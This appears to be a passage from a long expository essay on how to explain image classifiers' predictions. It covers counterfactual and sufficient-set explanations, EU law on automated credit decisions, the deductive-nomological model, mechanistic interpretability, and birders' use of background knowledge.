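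The two columns swap between the rows because the two kinds of set determine each other. Every sufficient set must share a feature with every change set. Otherwise, altering the change set could flip the label without touching the sufficient set, which is supposed to guarantee that label. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that the sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every change set, and vice versa. Suppose an identifier outputs "Bell's vireo" if it detects a long tail, or if it detects both an eye ring and a wingbar, and all three are visible. The sufficient sets are {tail} and {eye ring, wingbar}. Taking one feature from each gives the change sets, {tail, eye ring} and {tail, wingbar}.

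The OR rule is also a problem for the rough version of Woodward's account, which implies that neither mark alone explains the label. Woodward knew of such cases and excluded them by limiting his paper to explanations of general patterns. Sufficient sets handle these cases because each mark is a sufficient set by itself.

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes how a program finds a sufficient set for a neural network. The program writes the network and the permitted range of each feature as a set of formulas, then checks the features one at a time. It drops a feature if the formulas prove that the label stays the same whatever value that feature takes, and keeps it otherwise. The remaining set is provably sufficient, a guarantee that heatmaps lack, but it can depend on the order of checking. Under OR, for example, a program that checks the eye ring first drops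 it and reports the wingbar.

For photographs, the guarantee covers every possible grid of pixels, including ones no camera would produce, so a sufficient set may have to contain a large part of the picture unless the user adds background constraints. The calculations are also demanding. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) names monotonicity as the most important assumption behind computing such explanations. Monotonicity means that raising a feature's value never moves the output to a lower class. A lender's model might meet this condition for income, but brightening a pixel can count as evidence for a species in one photograph and against it in another.

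### A speckle that flips the label

The smallest change to an image that turns a network's answer from "Bell's vireo" into "gray vireo" may be a speckle that people can barely see. A program called DeepFool searches for such changes. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such a change is "a counterfactual by a different name". Describing the speckle would satisfy the definition of a counterfactual explanation and say something true about the network, but it would tell a birder almost nothing about why the network answered as it did.

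One reply is to choose a better measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues point out that most methods for fooling networks favour tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a useful explanation changes a few things that people can name. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because one of the attacks they cite alters a single pixel. They also reply that x′ must be possible as well as close. The speckled picture seems to lie just outside the range of real photographs, so it doesn't show how a real bird could have looked different. They conceded in 2017 that researchers would need better ways to describe that range before counterfactual explanations of images could be reliable.

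Woodward's account offers a further reply. We can use the formula for the wire to answer a range of what-if questions, because it still holds as the charge and the distance change. The speckle lets us answer only one such question about one photograph, and it doesn't show what a different speckle would do. By this standard it is a fragment of an explanation at best. But the same is true of the loan applicant's £45,000, which does not show whether £40,000 and a smaller debt would have been enough. A single counterfactual explanation gives much less than Woodward requires, even when the altered input is realistic.

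### Many answers to one question

The number of possible answers can be very large. Suppose a model checks for 20 field marks and outputs "Bell's vireo" as long as it detects at least 11. If all 20 are visible, hiding any ten changes the label, and there are 184,756 ways to choose those ten.

Lipton's paper helps to explain why this happens. Ordinary what-if questions go from a change in a cause to its effect, and they often have a clear answer. A counterfactual search starts with a different outcome and works back to what would have had to change earlier. Lipton agrees with the philosopher David Lewis that such backward questions are usually much vaguer. If Johnson had not won the race, the reason might have been that he had trained less, fallen, or faced a faster rival. Naming a foil narrows the question, but Lipton leaves open what an explanation should include when the actual case differs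 from the foil in several ways.

Which change counts as the smallest depends on the distance function, and somebody has to choose that function. A lender could choose one under which the smallest change never involves a feature it would rather not mention. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactual explanations, selected partly by what the person is able to change, so that one of them is more likely to be useful. The selection still depends on judgements about the person and the purpose, which the model cannot supply.

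### The model's output and the world

Counterfactual explanations describe what the model "believes", as Wachter and colleagues put it, which need not match reality. If a network predicts storms from barometer readings, turning the needle by hand will change its forecast, so the reading explains the forecast but not the storm. Painting over the gap in a vireo's eye ring in a photo may change the label, but the bird is still a Bell's vireo. A prediction can even flip when the only change is to a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the target but helps the model remove noise from one that does.

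The difference matters most when people treat an explanation as advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to estimate diabetes risk for women of Pima heritage. According to one explanation of its output, a two-hour insulin level of 154.3 would have given a risk score of 0.51. But a woman who changed her insulin level might not change her risk of diabetes, and she might be unable to change it without also affecting her glucose or weight, which the explanation holds constant. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal relations between features, because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They add that people can use counterfactual explanations to look for mistakes in their records. This defence holds for records, since a wrong income figure in a file can change without anything else changing, but it doesn't cover advice about what to do next.

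Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, take the opposite course and build the causal model. Their interventions change concepts, such as gray hair, instead of pixels. One component represents how the concepts affect each other, so that making a person older also makes gray hair and glasses more likely. A second component, an image generator, redraws the photograph to fit the new concepts, and the classifier then labels the new picture. The explanation is the probability that the intervention changes the label:

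P(ŷ becomes ŷ′ after do(z = z′) | x, ŷ)

Here ŷ is the label the classifier gave to picture x, ŷ′ is the alternative label, and do(z = z′) means setting concept z to z′ by intervention. Every change has to correspond to a named concept, so faint speckles cannot serve as explanations.

Bjøru and colleagues tested this on a network that labels celebrities' faces as young or old. Among people whom the network had labelled young, giving them gray hair changed the label to "old" with a probability of 0.318, compared with 0.002 for adding glasses and 0.972 for making the person older. The effect of gray hair was much stronger for men (0.580) than for women (0.181). One man's label changed when the generator turned his hair gray but left his age alone, so gray hair explains the network's output for the new picture even though that output was wrong. A popular heatmap method highlighted the area around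 the same man's eyes and one of his ears, but didn't show why those areas mattered.

These results depend on several assumptions. The researchers used a large language model to help decide which concepts cause which, and they checked by eye that the generator changed only what it should. The generator sometimes made faces slightly older or younger by accident, which could flip a label on its own. In unusual cases, two causal models that fit the data equally well can give opposite explanations. The method can also find only the concepts on its list. If nobody had put "mesquite twigs" on the list for the bird network, the method could have attributed their influence to another concept or missed it.

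### What a credit-scoring firm has to tell people

European law now gives counterfactual explanations a modest role. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that people are entitled to an explanation of such decisions.

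In the case behind the court's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and cited trade secrecy as a reason not to say more. This was close to an attribution with equal scores, and an Austrian court found that it did not let her understand how the firm had arrived at her score. An expert appointed by a second Austrian court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value.

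According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The court rejected a detailed description of every step for the same reason, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. Trade secrecy does not automatically defeat the request. A firm that relies on it must show the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the interests on each side.

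The court adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The court offers this counterfactual explanation as one suitable way to be transparent, but does not require it in every case. It might not be enough alone, because a person told "You would have got the contract with a different address" learns about one feature the firm used but not about any others, such as age or sex, that also affected the score.

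## Describing the computation inside the network

The Court of Justice held that neither an algorithm nor a description of its every step is a suitable explanation for the people the algorithm affects. Some philosophers hold that a complete description of the steps does explain the output, however hard the description is to follow. Other researchers look for the explanation in the network's working parts and how those parts combine.

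Counterfactual explanations and attributions that satisfy implementation invariance do not depend on how a network computes its outputs. People who study the computation inside the network think it matters, partly because nobody can test a network on every photograph, and understanding the computation may help predict what the network will do on untested ones.

### Deriving the label from the weights

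In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim proposed the deductive-nomological model of explanation ("nomological" means, roughly, lawful). On this model, an explanation is an argument of the following form:

Laws: L₁, …, Lₙ

Particular conditions: C₁, …, C_k

Therefore: E, the event to be explained

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out the conditions for a deductive-nomological explanation. The premises must be true, they must logically imply the event being explained, and they must include at least one law without which the argument fails. For example, Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities together imply where Mars will be next year. The argument explains the event by showing that it was to be expected. A generalisation that merely happens to be true does not count as a law. "All gases expand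 when heated under constant pressure" can help explain why a gas expanded, but "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" cannot explain why one of them is bald.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, apply the model to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. Their lawlike premises describe the network's weights, its connections, and the rule that assigns each image to its most probable class. The particular conditions are the image's pixel values, and the label follows from these and the premises by arithmetic.

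The bird identifier with two features shows what such a derivation contains. Let r be 1 if the eye ring is visible and w be 1 if the wingbar is. Small networks could compute the AND and OR rules like this:

AND: score = max(r + w − 1, 0)

OR: score = 1 − max(1 − r − w, 0)

The AND and OR formulas both give 1 when both marks are visible. Shapley values and integrated gradients assign 1/2 to each mark under either rule, but the formulas show that a single mark gives 0 under AND and 1 under OR.

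A real network has millions of weights instead of two or three, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that its output is still explainable. Suppose we explain why a magnet moves a steel ball across a table by citing the law that magnets attract iron. A physicist could replace that law with several more detailed laws that together imply it. The argument would be longer and harder to follow, but it would still be a valid deduction from laws. Their indefeasibility thesis is that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon less explainable, although it does reduce understanding. On their account, understanding a phenomenon requires having an explanation of it, but people can have an explanation that they do not understand.

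They explain the mammogram network's accuracy separately. The network agreed with expert radiologists on 77% of images across the four categories in tests, and on 90% in clinical use. They use Hempel's model for statistical laws, in which the premises make an event probable instead of certain, and cite the training procedure and the 41,479 training images.

Erasmus and colleagues defend the thesis for four philosophical accounts of explanation. Prasetya (2022) accepts it for all four but argues that neural networks are not explainable on a fifth, the unificationist account. On that account, explaining means giving a unified account of many different phenomena. Whether the thesis holds therefore depends on which accounts of explanation one accepts.

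### The flagpole and the hexed salt

A standard objection to Hempel's model concerns a flagpole. If the pole has height h and the sun stands at angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length

s = h / tan θ

Deducing a fact from laws is not enough to explain it. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Deducing the shadow's length from the pole's height seems to explain the length. We can deduce the height from the shadow just as validly, using the same law, but that doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high.

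The same thing happens with models. Suppose a lender's score is 2 × income − 3 × debt, with both amounts in thousands of pounds. From a score of 50 and an income of 40, we can deduce a debt of 10, but the score does not explain the debt. For networks, we can fix this by allowing only derivations that follow the computation from the input through the layers to the output. But that direction comes from facts about what produces what, which Hempel's model leaves out.

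Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that critics attribute such problems to a neglect of causation, and that Woodward's account may help with some questions about AI. They reject it as the test of explainability because they read it as requiring explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", and they think a less satisfying explanation is still an explanation.

They treat irrelevant premises the same way. They think that adding claims about "hexed salt" to a good explanation of why salt dissolves makes the explanation much worse without destroying it. They add that the complexity of accurate networks isn't irrelevant in this way, but some of it is irrelevant to a single prediction. Many networks replace negative results with zero, and when a unit outputs zero for a photograph, the weights leading out of it have no effect on that photograph's label. A full list of weights includes them without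 marking them as irrelevant.

### Whether weights can be laws

The philosopher Andrés Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that a list of weights fails Hempel's own conditions, one of which is that the premises must be true. He contends that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, produces a network with the same outputs.

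This would be a serious problem for someone trying to work out the weights from the data, but someone who has the model can read them directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights and architecture exactly and can intervene on it at any point. The objection does apply to outsiders. Even if the Austrian firm had given the woman a formula, she could not have checked by herself that the firm had used it.

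Páez also suggests that a model might give different predictions for the same inputs, which would rule out deterministic laws. But a trained classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same label each time, and Páez accepts later in the chapter that a trained model does not behave stochastically. He also complains that inputs interact in so many nonlinear ways that nobody can interpret the weights in terms of the original features. Erasmus and colleagues can agree, since they concede that such explanations are hard to understand.

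Hempel's objection about generality is much stronger. He required laws to be general in form and denied that a summary of particular facts could be one. A list of weights records that one connection has strength 0.3, another −1.2, and so on. It is more like a list of the school board's members that describes each one's hair than like the law about gases.

The weights determine the network's output for every possible photograph, so they can be used to answer what-if questions, as Woodward's formula for the charged wire can. But that formula holds for every long, straight wire, whereas a list of weights describes one network, and another training run would produce a different list. A defender of the weights as an explanation could count them among the particular conditions, along with the pixels, and treat the rules for computing a layer as the laws. But these rules are just arithmetic, and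 they are the same for a network that classifies birds and one that classifies mammograms.

Páez therefore seems right that the derivation is not an explanation of Hempel's kind, but it may still explain something. Biology and economics rely on generalisations that have exceptions or a narrow scope, and some philosophers conclude from this that explanations don't need laws.

Another weakness of the derivation is that every network has one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a complete record of the computation on input x is a formal proof that f(x) = y, but they say it is typically not a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Even a network that had memorised random labels would be explainable by derivation, so we learn nothing specific about a network by calling it explainable in this sense.

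### Parts, operations and organisation

Biologists rarely explain by deduction from laws. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, searched journal titles for "mechanism" and "protein synthesis" and found 302 that contained both. A similar search with "law" found none. They also describe a regularity in cells, which make at most three molecules of ATP for each molecule of oxygen they use in the last phase of respiration. This regularity itself needs an explanation, which is that the main process that forms ATP occurs three times in the sequence of reactions that ends in water.

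On one definition, a mechanism is a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what those parts do, and how they are organised. In the heart, for example, the chambers contract and relax, the valves stop blood from flowing backwards, and the timing and layout of these parts allow the heart to pump blood. Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, give a similar definition in terms of entities and activities that together produce regular changes.

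Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, want researchers to study trained networks in the same way. They grant that LIME and counterfactual explanations are useful for particular questions, but argue that no collection of such answers shows how a system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone, an error that ordinary reliability tests had not predicted. A heatmap could have highlighted the label without showing why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the network found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

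Páez objects that networks contain no mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. Such mechanisms have parts with locations in space and time, while a network is a mathematical function, and each run may use different physical components of the computer. The objection counts against a literal comparison with the heart, but it has less force against a causal claim that researchers can test by changing one unit's output during a run and checking whether the label changes. Páez says that a counterfactual account such as Woodward's would suit machine learning better, because it does not depend on physical mechanisms.

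### How one classifier detects curves

In the best-known early attempt to describe such a mechanism in an image classifier, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into everyday categories. They published the work in the online journal Distill, mainly in 2020 and 2021, and Kästner and Crook use it as their main example.

The researchers began by asking what each unit in the first five layers responds to. For each one, a program adjusted the pixels of an artificial image to make the unit's output as high as possible:

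x* = arg max_x a_i(x)

Here a_i(x) is the output of unit i for image x. Some of the resulting images contained lines, others colour contrasts, and others curves. The researchers sorted the units into families accordingly.

They then followed the weights backwards from the curve units to see which earlier units fed them. Near the input, filters respond to small striped patches at particular angles. The next layers combine these into rough lines, and then into lines and early curves, which the curve units combine. The researchers call a connected group of units that does one job a circuit. This circuit includes about 50,000 parameters, but they could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

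An artificial image that looks like a curve is weak evidence that a unit detects curves, since researchers can easily see what they hope to see. Olah and colleagues also checked how the curve units responded to real photographs. To test whether the units were detecting only a few particular curved objects, they used artificial curves with different fills and colours, and found that these differences did not matter. One of them then built a curve detector by hand, setting the weights according to their description of the circuit. It responded to the same test images in much the same way as the trained circuit, which should not have happened if the description were badly wrong.

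A category such as "car" takes more steps to explain than a curve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, citing the same research, give the example of internal features in InceptionV1 that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. A full explanation of one "car" label would have to trace these features back to the pixels and forward to the final score, and show that changing them changes the label.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three requirements from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activity represents something. Suppose we want to show that a pattern in the bird network represents a broken eye ring. First, the pattern must carry information about the ring, so that a simple program could use it to determine whether the ring is broken. Second, the network must use that information, so removing it should make the network worse at naming birds. Third, the pattern must be able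 to misrepresent the input, so copying it into the network when the input is a bird with a complete ring should make the network more likely to treat that ring as broken.

### Features spread across neurons

Curve units are convenient because each one corresponds to something people can name. Often no such unit exists. For example, removing a bird classifier's supposed wing neuron might barely change its predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the important variables in a network's computation are generally not neurons or weights, and that researchers have to discover these variables as physicists discovered subatomic particles.

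One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns a dictionary of features from the activity in one layer of the first. It approximates the layer's activations h as

h ≈ ĥ = b + Σ_j a_j d_j

where b is a constant, each d_j is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and a_j is how strongly that pattern is present. A common training method minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j |a_j|

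The first term penalises errors in the approximation, and the second pushes most of the a_j to zero, so only a few dictionary entries are active for any photograph. In the bird network, one entry might respond to broken eye rings even though no single neuron does.

The method assumes that a network's features are sparse and additive. If they are not, the dictionary may split or merge them. The training objective also does not require an entry to matter to the final label, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that some entries have little effect on the model's performance. Researchers can also make the dictionary larger whenever it fits badly. They can test a dictionary by replacing the network's real activations with the approximate ones and measuring how much worse the network performs.

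Dictionary entries are only parts. A circuit says how parts work together, and researchers judge a proposed circuit by three criteria. It should reproduce the network's behaviour (faithfulness), it should contain no unnecessary parts (minimality), and it should respond as the whole network does when the same parts are removed from both (completeness). For a circuit C in a model M, completeness requires the difference

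|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

to be small for every set K of parts in the circuit, where F measures performance and "\ K" means "with K removed".

The OR rule shows why completeness matters. Suppose the eye ring and the wingbar are both visible, and a researcher proposes a circuit with only the eye-ring detector. The circuit outputs 1, as the full network does, so it looks faithful. If the researcher then removes that detector from both, the circuit outputs 0 but the network still outputs 1, a difference of 1. The network still has the wingbar detector as a backup, which the proposed circuit left out. In larger networks, a circuit cannot always satisfy all three criteria at once, and the programs that search for circuits usually find only approximate answers.

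### Choosing between rival mechanisms

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions on its explanations. An explanation must be about the network itself, not the software around it. It must refer to things that really exist in the network. It must trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. And it must be falsifiable, meaning some test could show it to be wrong.

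They add a stricter version of faithfulness. A set of if-then rules might give the same labels as the bird network on every photograph and still reach them in another way. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. One of their examples is an account by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a small network trained on clock arithmetic, in which the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by n. The network represents each number by sines and cosines, as if placing it at an angle on a clock face. It then gives each possible answer c a score that depends on

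Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n)

for a few whole numbers k. On a 12-hour clock, if a = 9 and b = 5, then c = 2 makes every cosine equal to 1, its highest value, so 2 gets the highest score.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that analysed how simple networks perform the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms, both apparently valid. To help researchers choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true, and define most of them mathematically. In the table, E is the explanation, x_T is the data researchers had when they devised it, x_I is later data, and k(E) measures the explanation's complexity.

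| Virtue | What it requires | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | E makes the known data probable | P(x_T given E) |
| Precision | E makes narrow predictions | expected value of log P(x_T given E) |
| Co-explanation | E accounts for observations jointly | log of P(all the data given E) ÷ product of P(each item given E) |
| Fruitfulness | E predicts new data | P(x_I given E) |
| Simplicity | E posits few things or has a short description | k(E) or a similar measure, lower is better |
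| Being hard to vary | Small edits make E worse | local maximum of log P(x_T given E) − k(E) |
| Lawfulness | E appeals to general principles about networks | no formula |

Co-explanation, the least familiar of these, measures how much more probable an explanation makes several facts together than they would be if they were independent. Suppose one eye-ring detector decides the labels of two photographs, but the explanation leaves open whether the detector works. Each label might then have a probability of 1/2 of being correct, and so would both together, because they are either both right or both wrong. With two unrelated explanations, the probability of both being correct would be only 1/4. The shared mechanism doubles that probability, so it scores log 2. Being hard to vary counts against patching an explanation with exceptions that add complexity without improving the fit enough to justify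 it.

The definitions do not settle every dispute, because the virtues can conflict and researchers have not agreed on how to measure simplicity, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit. They also rate current methods by judgement rather than measurement. They rate both dictionaries and circuits as poor on lawfulness, and compare cataloguing a network's features to naming beetles without learning how the species evolved. Páez's complaint about lists of weights is similar, since a circuit, though far shorter, also describes one particular network.

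### How much of a network the accounts cover

The curve circuit in InceptionV1 has 50,000 parameters, roughly 1% of the network's several million. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the network's behaviour the circuit explains, since curves could matter a great deal for some labels and hardly at all for others.

A method called compact proofs offers a better measure. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and uses the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. If a classifier is right 95% of the time but the proven bound is only 60%, the explanation has missed much of what makes the classifier work. The proof also has to be short, because running the network on every possible input would give its exact accuracy without any insight. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate this method highly, but in 2025 they reported that nobody knew how to get informative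 bounds for much larger models.

In response to worries about scale, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers do not need to examine every parameter, because the same patterns recur across a network and an abstract description is often enough. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what kinds of mistake a model might make. It is less helpful for explaining why the model gave a particular photograph of a vireo its label, since the label may have depended on a part of the network that nobody has explained.

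### Naming the parts

Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that people explain things by using representations of mechanisms, such as diagrams or equations, and that a mechanism in nature does not explain anything by itself. On this view, a circuit that no one has described is not an explanation, even though it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the network itself contains implicit explanations for researchers to extract, but they accept that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts its audience already has.

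A representation does not have to use everyday words. An engineer could learn that unit 379 raises the score for "Bell's vireo" whenever units 12 and 40 are active, and use this to predict or change the network's output. The hand-built curve detector would have worked just as well if nobody had called it one. A mechanism can therefore explain a good deal to an engineer before anyone has named its parts, but a birder who asks about the label learns nothing from being told that unit 379 was active.

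Naming a part also adds a claim that can be false. Calling a unit a curve detector implies that it responds to curves in general, so Olah and colleagues had to rule out that it responded only to particular curved objects. A unit named "broken eye ring" might respond to any dark line on pale feathers. Some units may match no concept that people have. Kästner and Crook expect researchers to invent new concepts for these, as biologists have often done. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, without arguing for it, that people could understand most of what matters in such networks.

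Correctly naming what a circuit detects explains only part of a prediction. A radiologist might learn from a well-tested circuit that the mammogram network labels an image "dense" because it detects a certain white, cloudy texture. But no description of the circuit can explain why that texture indicates dense tissue, or why dense tissue matters to a patient, because the answers depend on facts about breasts and cancer.

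## Connecting the case to what people already know

Some researchers think an explanation of a model's prediction should describe the important features in terms its audience understands. They think it should also connect those features to the label using background knowledge, meaning facts people already know about the subject that are in neither the image nor the network. Their argument begins with how experts explain classifications to each other.

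### How birders and radiologists explain

The birder who identified the Bell's vireo circled parts of the bird and, as Pazzani and colleagues report, also described what made each part informative. The legs and bill were thicker than a warbler's, which showed that the bird was a vireo. Its broken eye ring, weak wingbars, longish tail and lack of bold "spectacles" showed that it was a Bell's vireo. The birder added that the gray vireo was the easiest species to confuse it with.

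In another of their interviews, a radiologist explained why a chest X-ray probably showed cancer that had spread. The radiologist outlined several nodules, described them as dense, numerous and of varying size, and also drew a line where the edge of the aorta would normally run. A heatmap could not have included that comparison, because it relied on the radiologist's general knowledge of chests.

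Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, observed seven radiologists and six trainees as they explained 12 chest X-rays to other practitioners. A typical explanation started by pointing out a region. The speaker then gave its appearance a radiological name, inferred a diagnosis from it and suggested what to do next. In a simplified example, a hazy blob is a "ground glass opacity", which suggests an infection such as COVID, given the pandemic. The pandemic is part of the reasoning even though it isn't visible in the X-ray. The speakers expressed uncertainty at every stage.

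Kaufman and Kirsh compare this with the output of a diagnostic program, which consisted of a heatmap, the label "pulmonary edema" and a probability of 0.824. The output included a region and a diagnosis but not the steps between them.

### Labelled arrows and heatmaps

Pazzani and colleagues tested whether those steps matter to users. They showed 21 expert birdwatchers photographs with either heatmaps or the labelled arrows found in bird guides. On a seven-point scale, the birders gave the arrows a median of 7 for emphasising the right areas and 6.5 for being helpful. The heatmaps got medians of 3 and 2. A standard program made the heatmaps, and its mistakes may partly explain their low ratings.

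A second experiment avoided that problem. The researchers asked 336 students who were not expert birders to learn to tell apart three pairs of similar species, such as western and Clark's grebes. After each guess, every student saw the correct answer. Some also saw labelled arrows, and others saw heatmaps that the researchers had drawn by hand to highlight the same features. Students with arrows needed significantly fewer attempts to get nine out of ten photographs right. Students with heatmaps did not do detectably better than those who saw only the answer, apparently because being shown where to look was of little use without knowing what to look for.

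The students were learning about birds, though, and no network was involved. This difference matters for the two networks that each found only one of a bird's two field marks. Pazzani and colleagues argue that users who mainly want to tell the bird from similar ones should hear about both marks. That explanation would teach them more about the bird than either heatmap did, but it would be wrong about one of the marks as an account of what either network used.

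Many users seem to want to learn about the subject. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of the Merlin bird identification app and showed them mock-ups of explanations for three of its identifications. Fourteen said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds on their own, and seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. An experienced birder who knew nothing about AI asked about the regions on a heatmap, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?"

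Fourteen participants preferred a mock-up that drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched them to similar parts in other photographs. They also tended to like lists of named features, since birders teach each other in a similar way. But several found "long beak" and "white body" too general and asked for birders' terms such as "wingbar". The numbers beside the features confused some participants, and one asked whether 1.7 was good. Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's network, so these reactions are about the form of an explanation, not its accuracy. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach beginners the wrong thing.

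### Why a list of features is not enough

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that everyday explanations are selective, social and, in Lipton's sense, contrastive. People expect one or two causes out of a possibly endless number. The explainer chooses those causes partly by guessing what the listener already believes.

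Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies arthropods. When a user asks why a picture shows a spider and not a beetle, the program answers that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. When the user asks for evidence that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". That answer may be accurate, but Miller finds that people are dissatisfied with statistical generalisations unless they come with a cause. A biologist could add that spiders inherited their eight legs from a common ancestor.

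Not all philosophers accept that explanations are contrastive. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations always involve a contrast and thinks that traditional theories can handle those that do. Even if he is right, people still need some basis for selecting from the available causes.

The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985) that similarity cannot explain why the members of a category belong together, because any two things are similar in endless ways. Plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms. People need something like a theory of the subject to decide which similarities count. If a guest at a party jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, other guests may conclude that he is drunk. They wouldn't list jumping into pools as a feature of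 drunk people, but it fits what they know about alcohol.

This helps explain why "because of the twigs" sounds absurd as a reason for calling a bird a Bell's vireo. Birders know that a species' markings are largely inherited and that a bird can change its perch in a second. They use habitat as a clue, but only because they know where each species tends to live. Critics object that Murphy and Medin conflate several problems, such as what makes a concept useful and what determines which things it refers to, and that theories help little with some of these. The argument about explanation depends only on the more modest claim that people judge a feature's relevance by what they know about the subject.

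Tan makes a related distinction among the explanations people write for labelled texts. Suppose the task is to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, using a passage with one sentence introducing the album, followed by "It was released on July 1, 1997". Someone can give evidence by highlighting the two sentences, or give a mechanism by explaining that "It" refers to the album and that the date is when it was released. Tan argues that evidence alone does not explain a label, because it doesn't show how the evidence leads to the label. A heatmap is evidence in this sense, so by Tan's standard it does not by itself explain a prediction.

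Tan separates both from a procedure, such as a rule that two people are married if the words "and his wife" come between their names. People can follow a procedure without understanding it, as they do when they use a cash machine. A mechanism doesn't have to be complete. The explanation of the album's date leaves out what a year is, because readers already know.

Tan also warns against treating people's explanations as a standard of correctness. Most drivers can predict that turning the key will start the car, but few can explain in detail why it does. People can also be wrong about how they reached their own judgements. In one study Tan cites, people used legitimate facts to justify university admission decisions they had based partly on race. A birder may therefore correctly explain why the bird is a Bell's vireo but misdescribe how they recognised it.

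### Fitting one bird into a general pattern

The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a reason to count such facts as part of an explanation. On his unificationist account, which he developed in the 1980s, science explains by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. A simple pattern for identifying birds might be:

1. Bird b lives in region R and has marks M.
2. In region R, only species S has marks M.
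3. Therefore, b belongs to species S.

Birders can fill in these letters for vireos, grebes and hawks. The second premise also fits a broader pattern about how populations separate and pass on different traits. Someone who learns why this bird is a Bell's vireo therefore also learns how to explain many other cases.

Kitcher's account rules out the explanation that hexed salt dissolves because someone hexed it. Ordinary salt dissolves too, so a pattern that leaves out the hex covers more cases. Kitcher also requires patterns to be stringent, which means that they must limit what people can put in the blanks. This excludes patterns that fit everything too easily, such as "The network is always right, and it said S, so the bird is an S", which covers every photograph but places almost no restriction on what can replace S.

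Unification supports using background knowledge to explain why the bird is a Bell's vireo. An explanation of why the network classified it as one can also use birders' knowledge, but it needs some evidence that the network responds to the features birders talk about.

### Looking for named concepts inside a network

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, a method of looking for such evidence. It tests whether a network is sensitive to a concept, meaning a property that people have a name for, such as "striped". To test for wingbars, researchers collect photographs of birds with wingbars and a set of random photographs, run both sets through the network, and record the activity h(x) in one layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards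 the wingbar side.

The sensitivity of the score for species k to the concept is

S(x) = ∇f_k(h(x)) · v

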